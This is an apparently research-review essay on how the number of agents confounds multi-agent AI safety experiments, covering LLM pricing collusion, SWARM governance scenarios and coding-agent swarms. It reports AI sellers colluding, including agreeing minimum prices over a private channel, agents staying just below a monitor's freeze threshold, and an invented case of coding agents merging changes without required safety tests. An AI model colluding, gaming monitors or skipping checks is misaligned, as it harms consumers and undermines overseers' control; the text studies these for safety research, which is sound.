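Sellers collude when they jointly keep prices above the competitive level, the price at which no seller could earn more that round by changing only its own price. They can do this without an agreement if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns that high prices alone don't prove collusion in this sense. Most of the experiments below measure only prices and profits.

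Many of them use the same simulated market. Each unit costs a seller 1, and the share of customers who buy from seller i at price $p_i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{4(2-p_i)}}{1+\sum_j e^{4(2-p_j)}}$$

where the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' total profit, is 2.05. The harm to customers is the loss of consumer surplus, which is the value of what they buy minus what they pay. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculates that it falls from 1.02 per round at the competitive price to 0.36 at the monopoly price.

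### The temptation to undercut

Suppose n sellers offer identical products at a shared high price and split a total profit of Π per round equally. A seller that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market and earns almost Π once. The others then revert to competition, which leaves everyone with zero profit from then on. Let δ be the weight that a seller gives to profit in the next round compared with profit now. Sticking to the high price is at least as good as cheating if

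$$\frac{\Pi}{n}\,(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots) = \frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)} \ge \Pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

Each extra seller reduces the share a colluding seller keeps, but not the gain from cheating. The condition assumes equal costs, enough capacity for one seller to serve every buyer, no known final round, and punishment that never ends. It also assumes the other sellers always see a price cut before the next round.

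*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the last assumption for two sellers by letting a rival detect cheating with probability ρ. Its formula, extended to n sellers of identical products, gives a minimum weight of (n − 1)/(n − 1 + ρ). The table compares this with the simple condition and with the simulated market above, where an undercutting seller wins only some of its rivals' customers.

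| Sellers | Identical products | Identical products, half of all cheating detected | Simulated market, monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Experimenters often set δ to 0.95, which satisfies the simple condition for up to 20 sellers. If collusion in such an experiment weakens as the number of sellers rises from two to five, the temptation to cheat can't be the reason unless sellers miss most price cuts. A likelier reason is that larger groups find it harder to settle on a shared price, a difficulty the condition doesn't cover.

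### Learning algorithms and human sellers

Before language models, researchers studied this question with Q-learning, in which a program learns the long-run value of each price by trial and error. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that such programs learned to charge high prices without communicating, and to punish price cuts before gradually returning to cooperation. Their profit measure, which later studies adopted, is

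$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. With two sellers, Δ was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. Calvano and colleagues call the finding robust to changes in the number of sellers, which means that collusion persisted, not that it stayed equally strong. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of such simulations, describes one study that still found collusion with four firms, and another in which profits fell quickly as firms joined but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten.

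Adding a seller also makes the learning problem harder. A Q-learning program that can choose among 15 prices and remembers one round has to estimate 3,375 values in a market with two sellers, 50,625 with three and 759,375 with four. Weaker collusion in larger markets could therefore reflect incomplete learning. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) offers another explanation, that each program has less influence on whether the others cooperate when there are more sellers.

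Collusion also depends on how much the programs experiment with prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), another review, cites work in which enough experimentation prevented collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, prices lock in at either competitive or collusive levels once experimentation ends, regardless of the number of firms.

Collusion among human sellers seems to get harder as the number of firms grows, as theory predicts. Keppo and colleagues cite experiments by Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) as confirming this, although the participants in those experiments chose quantities instead of prices.

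Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, had people and Q-learning programs compete in the same markets with two or three sellers. At each market size, programs replaced people, so the number of AI agents changed but the number of sellers did not. In two-seller markets, prices stayed the same or rose as programs replaced people, and markets with only programs were always the most collusive. In three-seller markets, a single program made the market more competitive than one with only people, but with more programs prices could exceed those in human markets, especially if the people were inexperienced. Adding AI agents can therefore raise prices when they replace people, even if adding sellers would lower prices.

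Harrington (2024) uses a related comparison to test for unlawful coordination among firms that buy pricing software from the same developer. The average price adopters charge should rise with the number of adopters if the firms coordinated their decisions to adopt the software, but should not depend on that number if they decided independently.

### Language models with two to five sellers

Keppo and colleagues varied the number of sellers directly, using two to five copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The sellers saw up to 100 rounds of price history, and the prompt gave them a δ of 0.95. The study included ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each number of sellers.

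The published markups use 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, as the baseline for every market. But the competitive price falls as sellers join, so the table also compares each market with its own competitive price. The last column applies the market's formula, assuming every seller charges the listed price.

| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price at that size | Published markup | Markup over own benchmark | Consumer surplus lost per round |
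|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% | 0.20 |

With four sellers, the markup and customers' losses relative to a competitive market were about the same as with two. The five-seller figures understate the markup because 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in each run. The markup therefore falls between three and five sellers, but much less than the published markups suggest, and its peak at three sellers contradicts the theory. Three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, though this may be partly because it is a round number.

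Keppo and colleagues also report that prices took longer to converge in larger markets, averaging 195 rounds with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. No five-seller market converged. Prices count as converged if no two sellers' prices differ by more than 5% for 100 rounds in a row, which is a stricter test for five sellers, who form ten pairs, than for two, who form one. The test also doesn't measure collusion, since two sellers instructed to care only about immediate profit converged too, at the competitive price.

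Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared markets with two and three sellers, using the appropriate benchmarks for each. Of the eight models they tested at both sizes, the four that earned more than the competitive profit were all less collusive with three sellers than with two.

| Model | Δ with two sellers | Δ with three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
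| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |

This result is the clearest support for the theory among language models, but each three-seller figure comes from only six runs. For one of the two prompts, Sonnet's Δ had a standard deviation of 0.69 across three runs. The scores are also averages over all 300 rounds, so three sellers would score lower if they reached the same price but took longer to do so.

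The other four models earned less than the competitive profit. Three of them had a Δ closer to zero with three sellers than with two, and Lee and Park describe this as less destructive competition for two of the models. But the Δ of sellers that charge exactly their costs, and so earn no profit, also moves closer to zero, from −1.95 with two sellers to −0.93 with three. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's Δ went from −1.13 to −0.59, which put its profit 58% of the way from the competitive level down to zero with two sellers and 63% of the way with three. By that measure, its price-cutting was slightly more destructive in the larger market.

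Δ can also be low because prices are too high. In Lee's study, markets with four copies of GPT-5 nano had an average Δ of −0.15 and an average price of 2.62, well above the monopoly price. The high prices drove away so many customers that sellers earned little, and consumer surplus was lower than under a monopoly. If a study of seller numbers reported only Δ, readers could mistake such a market for a competitive one.

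Combining results from different studies would create a false trend. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.37 with two sellers and 0.19 with three in Lee and Park's study, but 0.79 with four in Lee's. Lee showed the agents 20 rounds of history, let them carry short notes forward and scored only the last 50 of 200 rounds. Lee and Park showed each agent only the previous round's prices and its own cumulative profit. These differences evidently affected the scores more than adding one or two sellers did.

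Anthropic tested the largest markets, with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without any direct channel, agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also describes as collusion. However, sellers with equal costs can also match prices when they compete, so judging whether these agents colluded requires knowing how far their prices exceeded cost, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't break down results by number of sellers, so readers can't tell whether eight agents colluded less than three.

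### Copies of one model

The predicted decline might be weak for copies of one model, because they may easily settle on the same price however many there are. In Lee's experiments, every Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude Haiku 4.5 seller at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model. Eight such copies would presumably open at the same price as readily as two. If each seller instead independently had a 90% chance of choosing the most common price, two sellers would both choose it 81% of the time, and eight would all choose it 43% of the time.

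The copies may also keep prices high for reasons other than fear of punishment. In four of 20 runs, four Gemini sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned 0.034 per round, less than half the competitive profit of 0.082. A seller that cut its price to about 1.79 would have earned 0.54 in that round, and even with permanent competition afterwards it would have earned more than by staying at 3.00. No value of δ makes it rational to stay at 3.00, so the theory can't explain these runs or predict how they would change with more sellers. More generally, when a rival newly undercut them after round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%.

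Similarity could weaken the temptation to cheat as well. Suppose that when one copy cuts its price, all the others make the same cut in the same round with probability r. The cut then earns Π with probability 1 − r but only Π/n with probability r, and the minimum weight on future profit becomes

$$\delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{1+(n-1)(1-r)}$$

With eight sellers, this falls from 0.88 at r = 0 to 0.58 at r = 0.8. The sellers would have to take the coincidence into account, perhaps after noticing that past cuts gained them little. But similarity can also end cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic describes, the agents could communicate but all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

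Larger markets may also become less collusive because they are more likely to include a model that disrupts the others. Only 11 of Lee's 100 runs with GPT-5 nano sellers settled on stable prices, compared with 102 of 120 without them. If a quarter of all sellers used such a model, at least one would be present in 44% of markets with two sellers, 68% with four and 90% with eight. This effect would not arise if all the sellers in a market were copies of a model that reliably settles on stable prices.

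Researchers could test whether similarity weakens the decline by running markets of two, four and eight sellers, some with copies of one model and others with a different model for each seller. If Δ and prices relative to the benchmarks for each market size stayed level for copies but fell in mixed markets, similarity would be the likely reason. Adding a scripted seller that undercuts the others would show whether copies still punish cheating in larger markets.

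In Lee's four-seller markets, Δ averaged 0.40 when all the sellers were copies of one model and 0.36 when there were two copies each of two models, so mixing alone made little difference. The average was 0.02 with four different models, but those markets always included GPT-5 nano, whose instability may account for much of the low score. For two sellers, Lee cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which mixed pairs colluded about as much as matching pairs, but those sellers chose quantities rather than prices. Together, the results would fit similarity mattering more in larger markets, but the two studies differ too much to establish this.

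## What else changes when agents are added to a simulation

In the pricing experiments, adding a seller also lowered the competitive price and made the convergence test stricter. In most simulations, other quantities also change with N unless the designer prevents it, and any of them can create a trend that looks like an effect of agent count or hide a real effect.

| What changes with N | How it can create or hide a size effect | Control |
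|---|---|---|
| Resources per agent | If capacity stays fixed, each agent's share shrinks, and shortages can look like worse behaviour. In public goods games with a fixed multiplier, each contributor's own return falls. | Scale the resource with N, and vary the individual return separately |
| Contacts per agent | If everyone can reach everyone, each agent hears from more others, which can speed up both agreement and the spread of harm. | Fix the number of contacts |
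| Rounds available | A run of fixed length can end before a behaviour reaches most of a large population. If agents take turns, each may also get fewer of them. | Fix the number of turns per agent, and continue until the outcome settles |
| Prompt length | Agents that read everyone's messages get longer prompts, and may miscount or overlook something. | Show each agent the same number of messages at every size |
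| Mix of agent types | The added agents may be more or less harmful than the original ones. | Keep each type's share constant, and vary the mix separately at one size |
| Total computing budget | More agents do more work, so they may find or break more things. | Compare sizes at equal total budget, then at equal budget per agent |
| Speaking order | Early speakers influence later ones, and an extra agent changes who speaks when. | Use many random orders at every size |
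| Stopping rule | Larger groups find it harder to meet a rule that requires every agent to agree. | Use a rule based on shares, and report runs that never finish |
| Scoring formula | Totals grow even if behaviour stays the same. When capacity grows with N, random overloads become more frequent but smaller relative to capacity. | Calculate several measures from the same runs, and check how identical behaviour scores at each size |
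| Rules stated as fixed numbers | Shutting down one agent after each failure removes a third of a group of three but 1% of a group of 100. | State rules as shares, and test several rules at each size |

Some of these controls conflict. For example, total compute and compute per agent can't both stay constant as N grows. A claim about agent count is therefore incomplete unless it includes what was held constant.

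A stopping rule can hide an effect as well as create one. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of causing harm in each round, and the run stops after the first round with any harm. With ten agents, a run lasts 10.5 rounds on average and has 0.1 harmful events per round, or about 1.05 per run. With a hundred agents, a run lasts only 1.6 rounds on average and has one harmful event per round, or about 1.6 per run. Harm per round is ten times as high with a hundred agents, but harm per run is only 1.5 times as high.

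Prompt length can produce a false threshold. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens (short pieces of text) at once, called its context window. If an agent reads a message of m tokens from each of N others, the messages fit only if Nm ≤ W, where W is the window size. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses this condition to explain why adding agents can eventually dilute the useful information. With 500-token messages and a 128,000-token window, an agent can read messages from at most 256 others. Beyond that, the simulator has to drop or shorten messages, so behaviour could change suddenly for a purely technical reason.

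### SWARM's seven scenarios

As the table shows, the seven SWARM scenarios that Aiersilan and Savitt tested differ in payoffs as well as in size, agent mix and rules. Outside harm is the damage that a bad interaction does to everyone outside it. The simulator temporarily freezes agents whose recent toxicity exceeds the freeze threshold.

| Scenario | N | Honest agents | Other agents | Gain, loss, outside harm | Tax | Freeze threshold |
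|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 3 | 1 opportunistic, 1 deceptive | 2, 1, 2 | 0% | none |
| Strict governance | 7 | 3 | 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 1 adversarial | 2.5, 1.5, 3 | 10% | 0.35 |
| Adaptive governance | 7 | 4 | 2 opportunistic, 1 adversarial | 2, 1, 2 | 5% | 0.70 |
| Adversarial red team | 8 | 4 | 4 adversarial, of which 2 adaptive | 3, 1.5, 2.5 | 5% | 0.60 |
| Threshold dancer | 8 | 2 | 3 cautious, 3 that stay just within the freeze limit | 2, 1, 2 | 5% | 0.80 |
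| Collusion detection | 8 | 3 | 2 opportunistic, 3 adversarial | 3, 1.5, 3 | 5% | 0.60 |
| Misalignment sweep | 10 | 4 | 2 opportunistic, 2 adversarial, 1 deceptive, 1 cautious | 2, 1, 2 | 5% | 0.70 |

Total welfare differed widely even between two scenarios with eight agents each. It was 110 in the red team scenario and 355 in the threshold dancer scenario.

Aiersilan and Savitt report, as one of their main results, that strict governance reduced welfare by 40%, from 181 to 108.5, without reducing toxicity. But the strict scenario also has two more agents, a different mix of agents and different payoffs, so the 40% figure combines the effect of governance with the effects of these differences. Welfare per agent fell by 57%. Governance clearly did reduce welfare. Their tests within the strict scenario are better evidence of its effect, because they change one rule at a time. Removing the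 tax raised welfare from 108.5 to 136, and raising the freeze threshold from 0.35 to 0.80 increased it to 147.

Every scenario lasts 300 steps, however many agents it has. If one agent starts an interaction in each step, as the paper's general description suggests, each agent in a group of ten gets half as many turns as each agent in a group of five. If every agent acts in each step, total welfare grows with the number of agents even if their behavior doesn't change. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute the high welfare in the misalignment sweep partly to its larger population, but the scenarios also differ in other ways, so the effect of population can't be isolated.

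### Unpriced harm and the purity paradox

The SWARM project page describes the higher welfare of populations with only 20% honest agents as a "purity paradox", and calls it a measurement artefact. SWARM measures welfare by adding up the agents' payoffs, so it leaves out harm to others unless that harm is deducted from the payoffs. The paradox disappears when ρ, the share of the harm deducted from the payoff of each party to an interaction, is at least 0.5.

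An invented example with the baseline payoffs shows how such a paradox can arise. In it, the less honest population interacts twice as often, but each interaction has a lower chance p of being beneficial.

| Population | Interactions | p | Welfare without outside harm | Outside harm | Welfare with outside harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 100 | 0.75 | 125 | 50 | 75 |
| 20% honest | 200 | 0.65 | 190 | 140 | 50 |

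The less honest population's welfare is 52% higher if we ignore outside harm and 33% lower if we subtract it. Both parties are penalized for the harm, so at a ρ of 0.5 their combined penalty equals the harm, which may be why the paradox disappears at that value.

Adding agents to a population could produce the same artefact. Adding 20 dishonest agents to five honest ones raises N from 5 to 25 and lowers the honest share from 100% to 20%. Even welfare per agent might rise, and a researcher would attribute the increase to the larger population rather than to the lower honest share.

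Aiersilan and Savitt also varied ρ directly. The scripted agents behaved the same way each time and toxicity stayed at 0.315, so only the charge for harm changed. The middle column is calculated from the payoff formulas and excludes taxes and other costs.

| ρ | Calculated welfare per interaction | Reported total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 262 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 97 |
| 1 | −0.21 | −68 |

Welfare is negative at ρ = 1 because the total counts the full harm twice, once for each party. The choice of ρ can also reverse the measured effect of adding agents. If the number of agents and the number of these interactions both doubled, with no change in behaviour, total welfare would rise from 262 to 524 at ρ = 0 and fall from −68 to −135 at ρ = 1.

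### Larger swarms and larger budgets

Adding agents usually also adds computing power. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities in two ways. In one, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. The coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities, and the independent agents found 21.

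Most of this difference disappears after adjusting for token use and for which code was searched. The swarm used 27 million tokens, while the independent agents used 6.5 million. The swarm found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 with 6.5 million tokens. Around half of its findings were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search, which leaves about 32, compared with 21 for the independent agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability on the core code.

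The swarm may still have had an advantage in choosing where to search. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so the methods complemented each other. But the experiment compared two ways of organising agents without varying the size of the swarm, so it provides no evidence about the effect of agent count.

Anthropic did vary agent count in another experiment, in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a computer game. It measured the share of proposed code changes that agents had merged into the shared project by the end. This share fell as swarms grew, but it fell steeply only for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

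All the agents in these swarms worked on a single game, so raising N from 10 to 80 increased the number of pairs whose work could conflict from 45 to 3,160. The time limit stayed the same, and changes still waiting at the end counted as unmerged. For example, if a project could merge 20 changes per hour for 12 hours and each agent proposed 12 changes, 10 agents would get all 120 merged, but 80 agents would get only 240 of 960 merged, or 25%.

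The newer models merged most of their changes even with 80 agents, so the time limit alone didn't cause the older models' results. However, the merge rate measures productivity rather than harm, and a high rate isn't necessarily a sign of good coordination. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files, whereas Sonnet 5 agents shared more code and still merged most of it.

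### Equal budgets and error amplification

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled for computing budget by giving single agents and teams the same maximum total number of reasoning steps. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, including financial analysis and software engineering. Teams ranged from 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70% worse on a planning task, and were 0.3% worse on average.

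With equal budgets, agent count had no statistically significant effect on average (p = 0.49). The effect did vary significantly with task difficulty, and extra agents helped less on tasks that a single agent already did well. The study covered only one to four agents, so its results can't be extrapolated to larger numbers.

Equal total budgets also become impractical in large groups. If a single agent gets 40 steps, four agents get ten each and 100 agents get less than one each. This study didn't match budgets exactly, since the teams' reported overhead was 58% to 515% of what the single agent used.

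Kim and colleagues also report that errors were "amplified" by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently, 7.8 when they debated as equals, 5.1 in a hybrid arrangement and 4.4 under a central coordinator. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of the work, describes this amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. A reader might conclude that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent.

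The success rates rule this out. Single agents succeeded in 46.6% of tasks on average and failed in 53.4%, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often. The independent teams succeeded in 37.0% of tasks, so they failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If n agents err independently and the system fails whenever an error survives, the system can fail at most n times as often as one agent, so a team of four can fail at most four times as often.

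The figure of 17.2 comes from a different measure, which estimates from the agents' logs how much extra work coordination failures cause. The figure is hard to reconcile even with that definition, because independent agents had the lowest overhead of any team, at 58%. The measure also didn't significantly predict performance after Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors. For a safety question, the relevant figure is the ratio of failure rates, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3.

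### The order in which agents speak

Reordering the same agents can change the outcome more than adding agents did in many of the experiments above. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents assess 5,760 invented credit applications. The agents acted as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each read the earlier agents' assessments, and the last made the decision.

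| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | about 21 points |

Starting with the risk manager generally led to the fewest approvals, and starting with the data scientist led to the most. The exact ranges are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. Its main text gives a minimum of 67% for the small Llama model and a range of 14 points for the large one. Even a 14-point range could hide a moderate effect of the number of agents, or be mistaken for one.

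The number of possible orders grows from 24 with four agents to about 3.6 million with ten, so testing every order soon becomes impractical. A random sample is enough to estimate the average. The small Llama model's approval rates had a standard deviation of 19 points between orders, so an average over 15 random orders would have a standard error of about 5 points. A study that used one order per group size could easily find a 20-point difference between group sizes by chance.

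Having all agents assess each application independently removes the order effect, but it can lead the system to approve almost every application. In that arrangement, a separate judge read all four assessments and made the decision. With the small Llama model, the system approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. With the large Llama model, approval still varied with credit score, at about 75% for applications with low scores and 90% for those with high scores.

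### Rules that change the result

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, kept three agents and their task the same and changed only the rule that determined which agent the game eliminated if they failed. The agents started with 12 units of resources between them and could give some up to reach a common target. Chen tested five rules with seven models in 33,924 games and measured fatality, the average share of agents eliminated. Changing the rule moved fatality by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model.

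| Model | Safest rule | Least safe rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Eliminate the richest agent (9%) | Eliminate the poorest agent (48%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Wait until the end, then eliminate everyone (23%) | Eliminate an agent by vote (76%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wait until the end, then eliminate everyone (0%) | Eliminate the richest agent (58%) |

The safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro was the least safe for Claude Haiku 4.5. The measured effect of group size might therefore depend on which rule and model a study uses.

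The wording of a rule can affect the outcome even when the payoffs don't change. In single-round games, GPT-5.1 groups let the poorest agent be the victim 81% of the time when the prompt named the poorest as the target, and 22% of the time when it didn't. The rate without that wording rose to 65% in three-round games, because agents could work out the rule from the first elimination.

Chen used only groups of three, but the rules would have different effects in larger groups. If a group fails once and then reaches its target, losing one agent means a fatality rate of 33% in a group of three and 3% in a group of 30. If the group never reaches its target, all the agents die at either size. Each agent's risk from one failed round also falls as the group grows, so agents may have less reason to contribute.

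### Stand-ins for live models

Replacing live models with stand-ins, such as the recorded probabilities in the naming game and the pre-written code in the free-riding games, removes some confounds. For example, the stand-ins don't read prompts, so longer prompts can't confuse them. If the same stand-ins produce different results when the number of agents changes, the cause must be interaction, the rules or the scoring.

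But stand-ins can't show how agent count changes the model's own responses. For example, GPT-4o's majority force fell as groups grew. If researchers had recorded its choices in groups of 50 and reused them for 1,000 agents, they would have overestimated how strongly the larger group followed its majority. The naming game avoids this problem because its prompt never mentions the population.

A limited set of recorded strategies can also leave out rare behaviour. If one in 1,000 of the strategies a model writes is dangerous, a set of 512, like those in the free-riding experiments, has a 60% chance of containing none. A simulation could then draw a million agents from that set and include no dangerous ones, whereas a million newly written strategies would include about 1,000.

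Scripted agents may also differ from live ones in how much they interact. In a supplementary test by Aiersilan and Savitt, agents based on Llama 3.1 8B made 305 proposals, eight times as many as scripted agents, while their payoffs were almost the same (0.544 and 0.551). If other agents accepted the same share of proposals and each accepted proposal did the same expected harm, a scripted simulation would predict the harm rate accurately but underestimate total harm by a factor of eight. In another test, GPT-4o Mini agents in a market with deceptive traders rejected about 73 of 80 offers.

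Agents that follow fixed scripts can't learn to avoid harmful partners. When Aiersilan and Savitt added an acceptance threshold that adapted during the run and penalized agents for outside harm, toxicity fell by 34%. In a larger population, adaptive agents might become more selective or have less experience with each partner, and a simulation with scripted agents wouldn't show either effect.

### Prompts that produce the result

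A simulation with live models can still produce an invalid result, because the prompt may determine the outcome. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) proposes six requirements for simulated societies of language models and applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to statistics from the researcher | 93% |
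| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 84% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards a result | 47% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | 38% |
| Realism | Researchers compare claims about people with data about people | 36% |

The audit found that 91% of the studies violated at least one principle. Six recent models correctly identified the purpose of an experiment in 65% of cases. The models also judged that 51% of prompts steered agents too much, but this figure is rough because the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

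Reproductions of earlier experiments show how much prompts can matter. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, and an average of 56% believed the false story. Without that instruction, 33% did. In another experiment, agents sometimes formed the patterns of friends and enemies that a well-known sociological theory predicts. They did so 61% of the time when the prompt listed all relationships, but only 34% of the time when they had to infer those relationships from conversation.

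A strong instruction could hide an effect of agent count by pushing the result close to its maximum at every group size. A model could also create such an effect by recognising the experiment, and only about one in ten studies of public goods and shared resources met the unawareness requirement. For example, if a model recognises a public goods game and has learned from its training data that larger groups cooperate less, telling it the group size might be enough to make it contribute less. Researchers could check for this by giving one agent the same situation several times and changing only the stated group size.

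The principles are meant for studies that draw conclusions about human societies, so some violations matter less for AI safety. For example, a population of identical copies violates the profile principle, but companies may well deploy many copies of one model.

The interaction principle can also conflict with controlling prompt length. Telling an agent that 600 of 1,000 others chose an option takes no more space than telling it that 6 of 10 did, but the agent then receives a statistic instead of interacting with the others. In one of the reproductions, agents' odds of changing their answers were about 1.5 times as high when they saw such counts as when they learned others' opinions through discussion. Summaries may therefore keep prompts short but make agents look more conformist.

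## How to test for a genuine scaling effect

An invented example shows how a researcher could separate an effect of agent count from the effects of other quantities that change with it. A software company's coding agents share one server that runs safety tests. Agents should test each change before merging it into the product, but they sometimes skip the test. In trials, five agents merged 6% of their changes untested, and 40 agents merged 35% untested. The company wants to know why the rate rose and what rate to expect with 500 agents.

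### Mechanism, measure and null model

At least two mechanisms could explain the increase. Agents may copy each other, because a shared log shows which changes skipped the tests. They may also be less willing to wait, because the server runs ten tests per hour however many agents need it. The researcher should write down what each mechanism predicts before running any simulations. For example, if agents copy each other, the harm rate should rise with N when they can see the log, even if the server keeps up with demand, and stay flat when they can't.

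The researcher should also choose the measure in advance, because a poor choice can produce a trend by itself. Suppose an agent working alone, with no queue, merges 4% of its changes untested, and each agent makes ten changes per run. If agents don't influence each other, the any-harm probability (the chance of at least one untested merge) is $1-0.96^{50}$, or 87%, with five agents and practically 100% with 40. At 40 agents, it therefore has almost no room to rise. The harm rate, here the share of changes merged untested, stays at 4% in both cases.

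A second null model can include the queue. The researcher records how long agents wait in runs with 40 agents, then makes lone agents with an empty log wait just as long. If the lone agents merge 18% of their changes untested, waiting can account for the increase from 4% to 18%, but the further increase to 35% needs another explanation.

### Crossing agent count with the confound

Next, the researcher runs every group size in four versions. Server capacity either stays at ten tests per hour or grows to two per hour for each agent, and the log is either visible or hidden. Isaac and Walker likewise varied group size and return separately. The table gives invented harm rates.

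| Agents | Fixed server, log hidden | Fixed server, log visible | Growing server, log hidden | Growing server, log visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| 10 | 7% | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| 20 | 12% | 22% | 4% | 11% |
| 40 | 18% | 35% | 4% | 14% |

With a growing server and a hidden log, adding agents does not change the harm rate. At 40 agents, waiting alone raises the rate by 14 percentage points, and the visible log alone raises it by 10. Together they raise it by 31, more than the sum, perhaps because agents that skip tests to avoid waiting give the others more examples to copy. The original trials always combined a fixed server with a visible log, so they could not have separated these effects.

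Which version of the server is correct depends on the company's plans. If it plans to keep one server for 500 agents, the queue is a real danger of adding agents, and a larger server would reduce it. If it plans to expand the server anyway, the last column is the relevant one.

That column is still confounded, because a larger group writes a longer log. Showing every agent only the 20 latest entries would test whether the increase depends on how many entries each agent reads. Using a placebo log of the same length, filled with changes that never needed testing, would test whether extra text alone has an effect.

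Bertalanič and Fortuna used such a placebo in their debate experiments, giving some agents answers to unrelated questions that were about as long as the answers debating agents saw. On the arithmetic problems, 30 agents with the placebo were about as diverse as 30 that reread their own answers, and far more diverse than 30 that debated. Debate therefore reduced diversity because of the content of the peers' answers, not the length of the prompts. But irrelevant text can also affect diversity. On MMLU-Hard, the fitted constants imply 1.5 effective agents with the placebo and 1.2 when agents reread their own answers.

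### How many runs a comparison needs

Forty agents that each make ten changes produce 400 decisions per run, but 50 such runs still provide only 50 independent observations.

Suppose a harmful event can happen at most once per run, and five runs pass without one. The highest true rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-p)^5 = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/5} \approx 45\%$$

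Twelve harmless runs bring the limit down to 22%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%.

Comparing two group sizes usually takes more runs. The number needed at each size, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

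where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates.

| True rates at the two sizes | Runs needed at each size |
|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 5% and 20% | 76 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

A graded measure can need far fewer runs. If the share of untested merges has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs, about 44 runs at each group size are enough to detect a 3-point difference with the same power.

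But the standard deviation could be much larger. An average harm rate of 14% could mean that every run is close to 14%, or that one run in nine reaches 94% while the rest stay at 4%. In the second case the standard deviation is about 28 points, and getting the same precision takes about 32 times as many runs. The company would also face a different danger, because most teams would be fine and a few would abandon testing almost completely.

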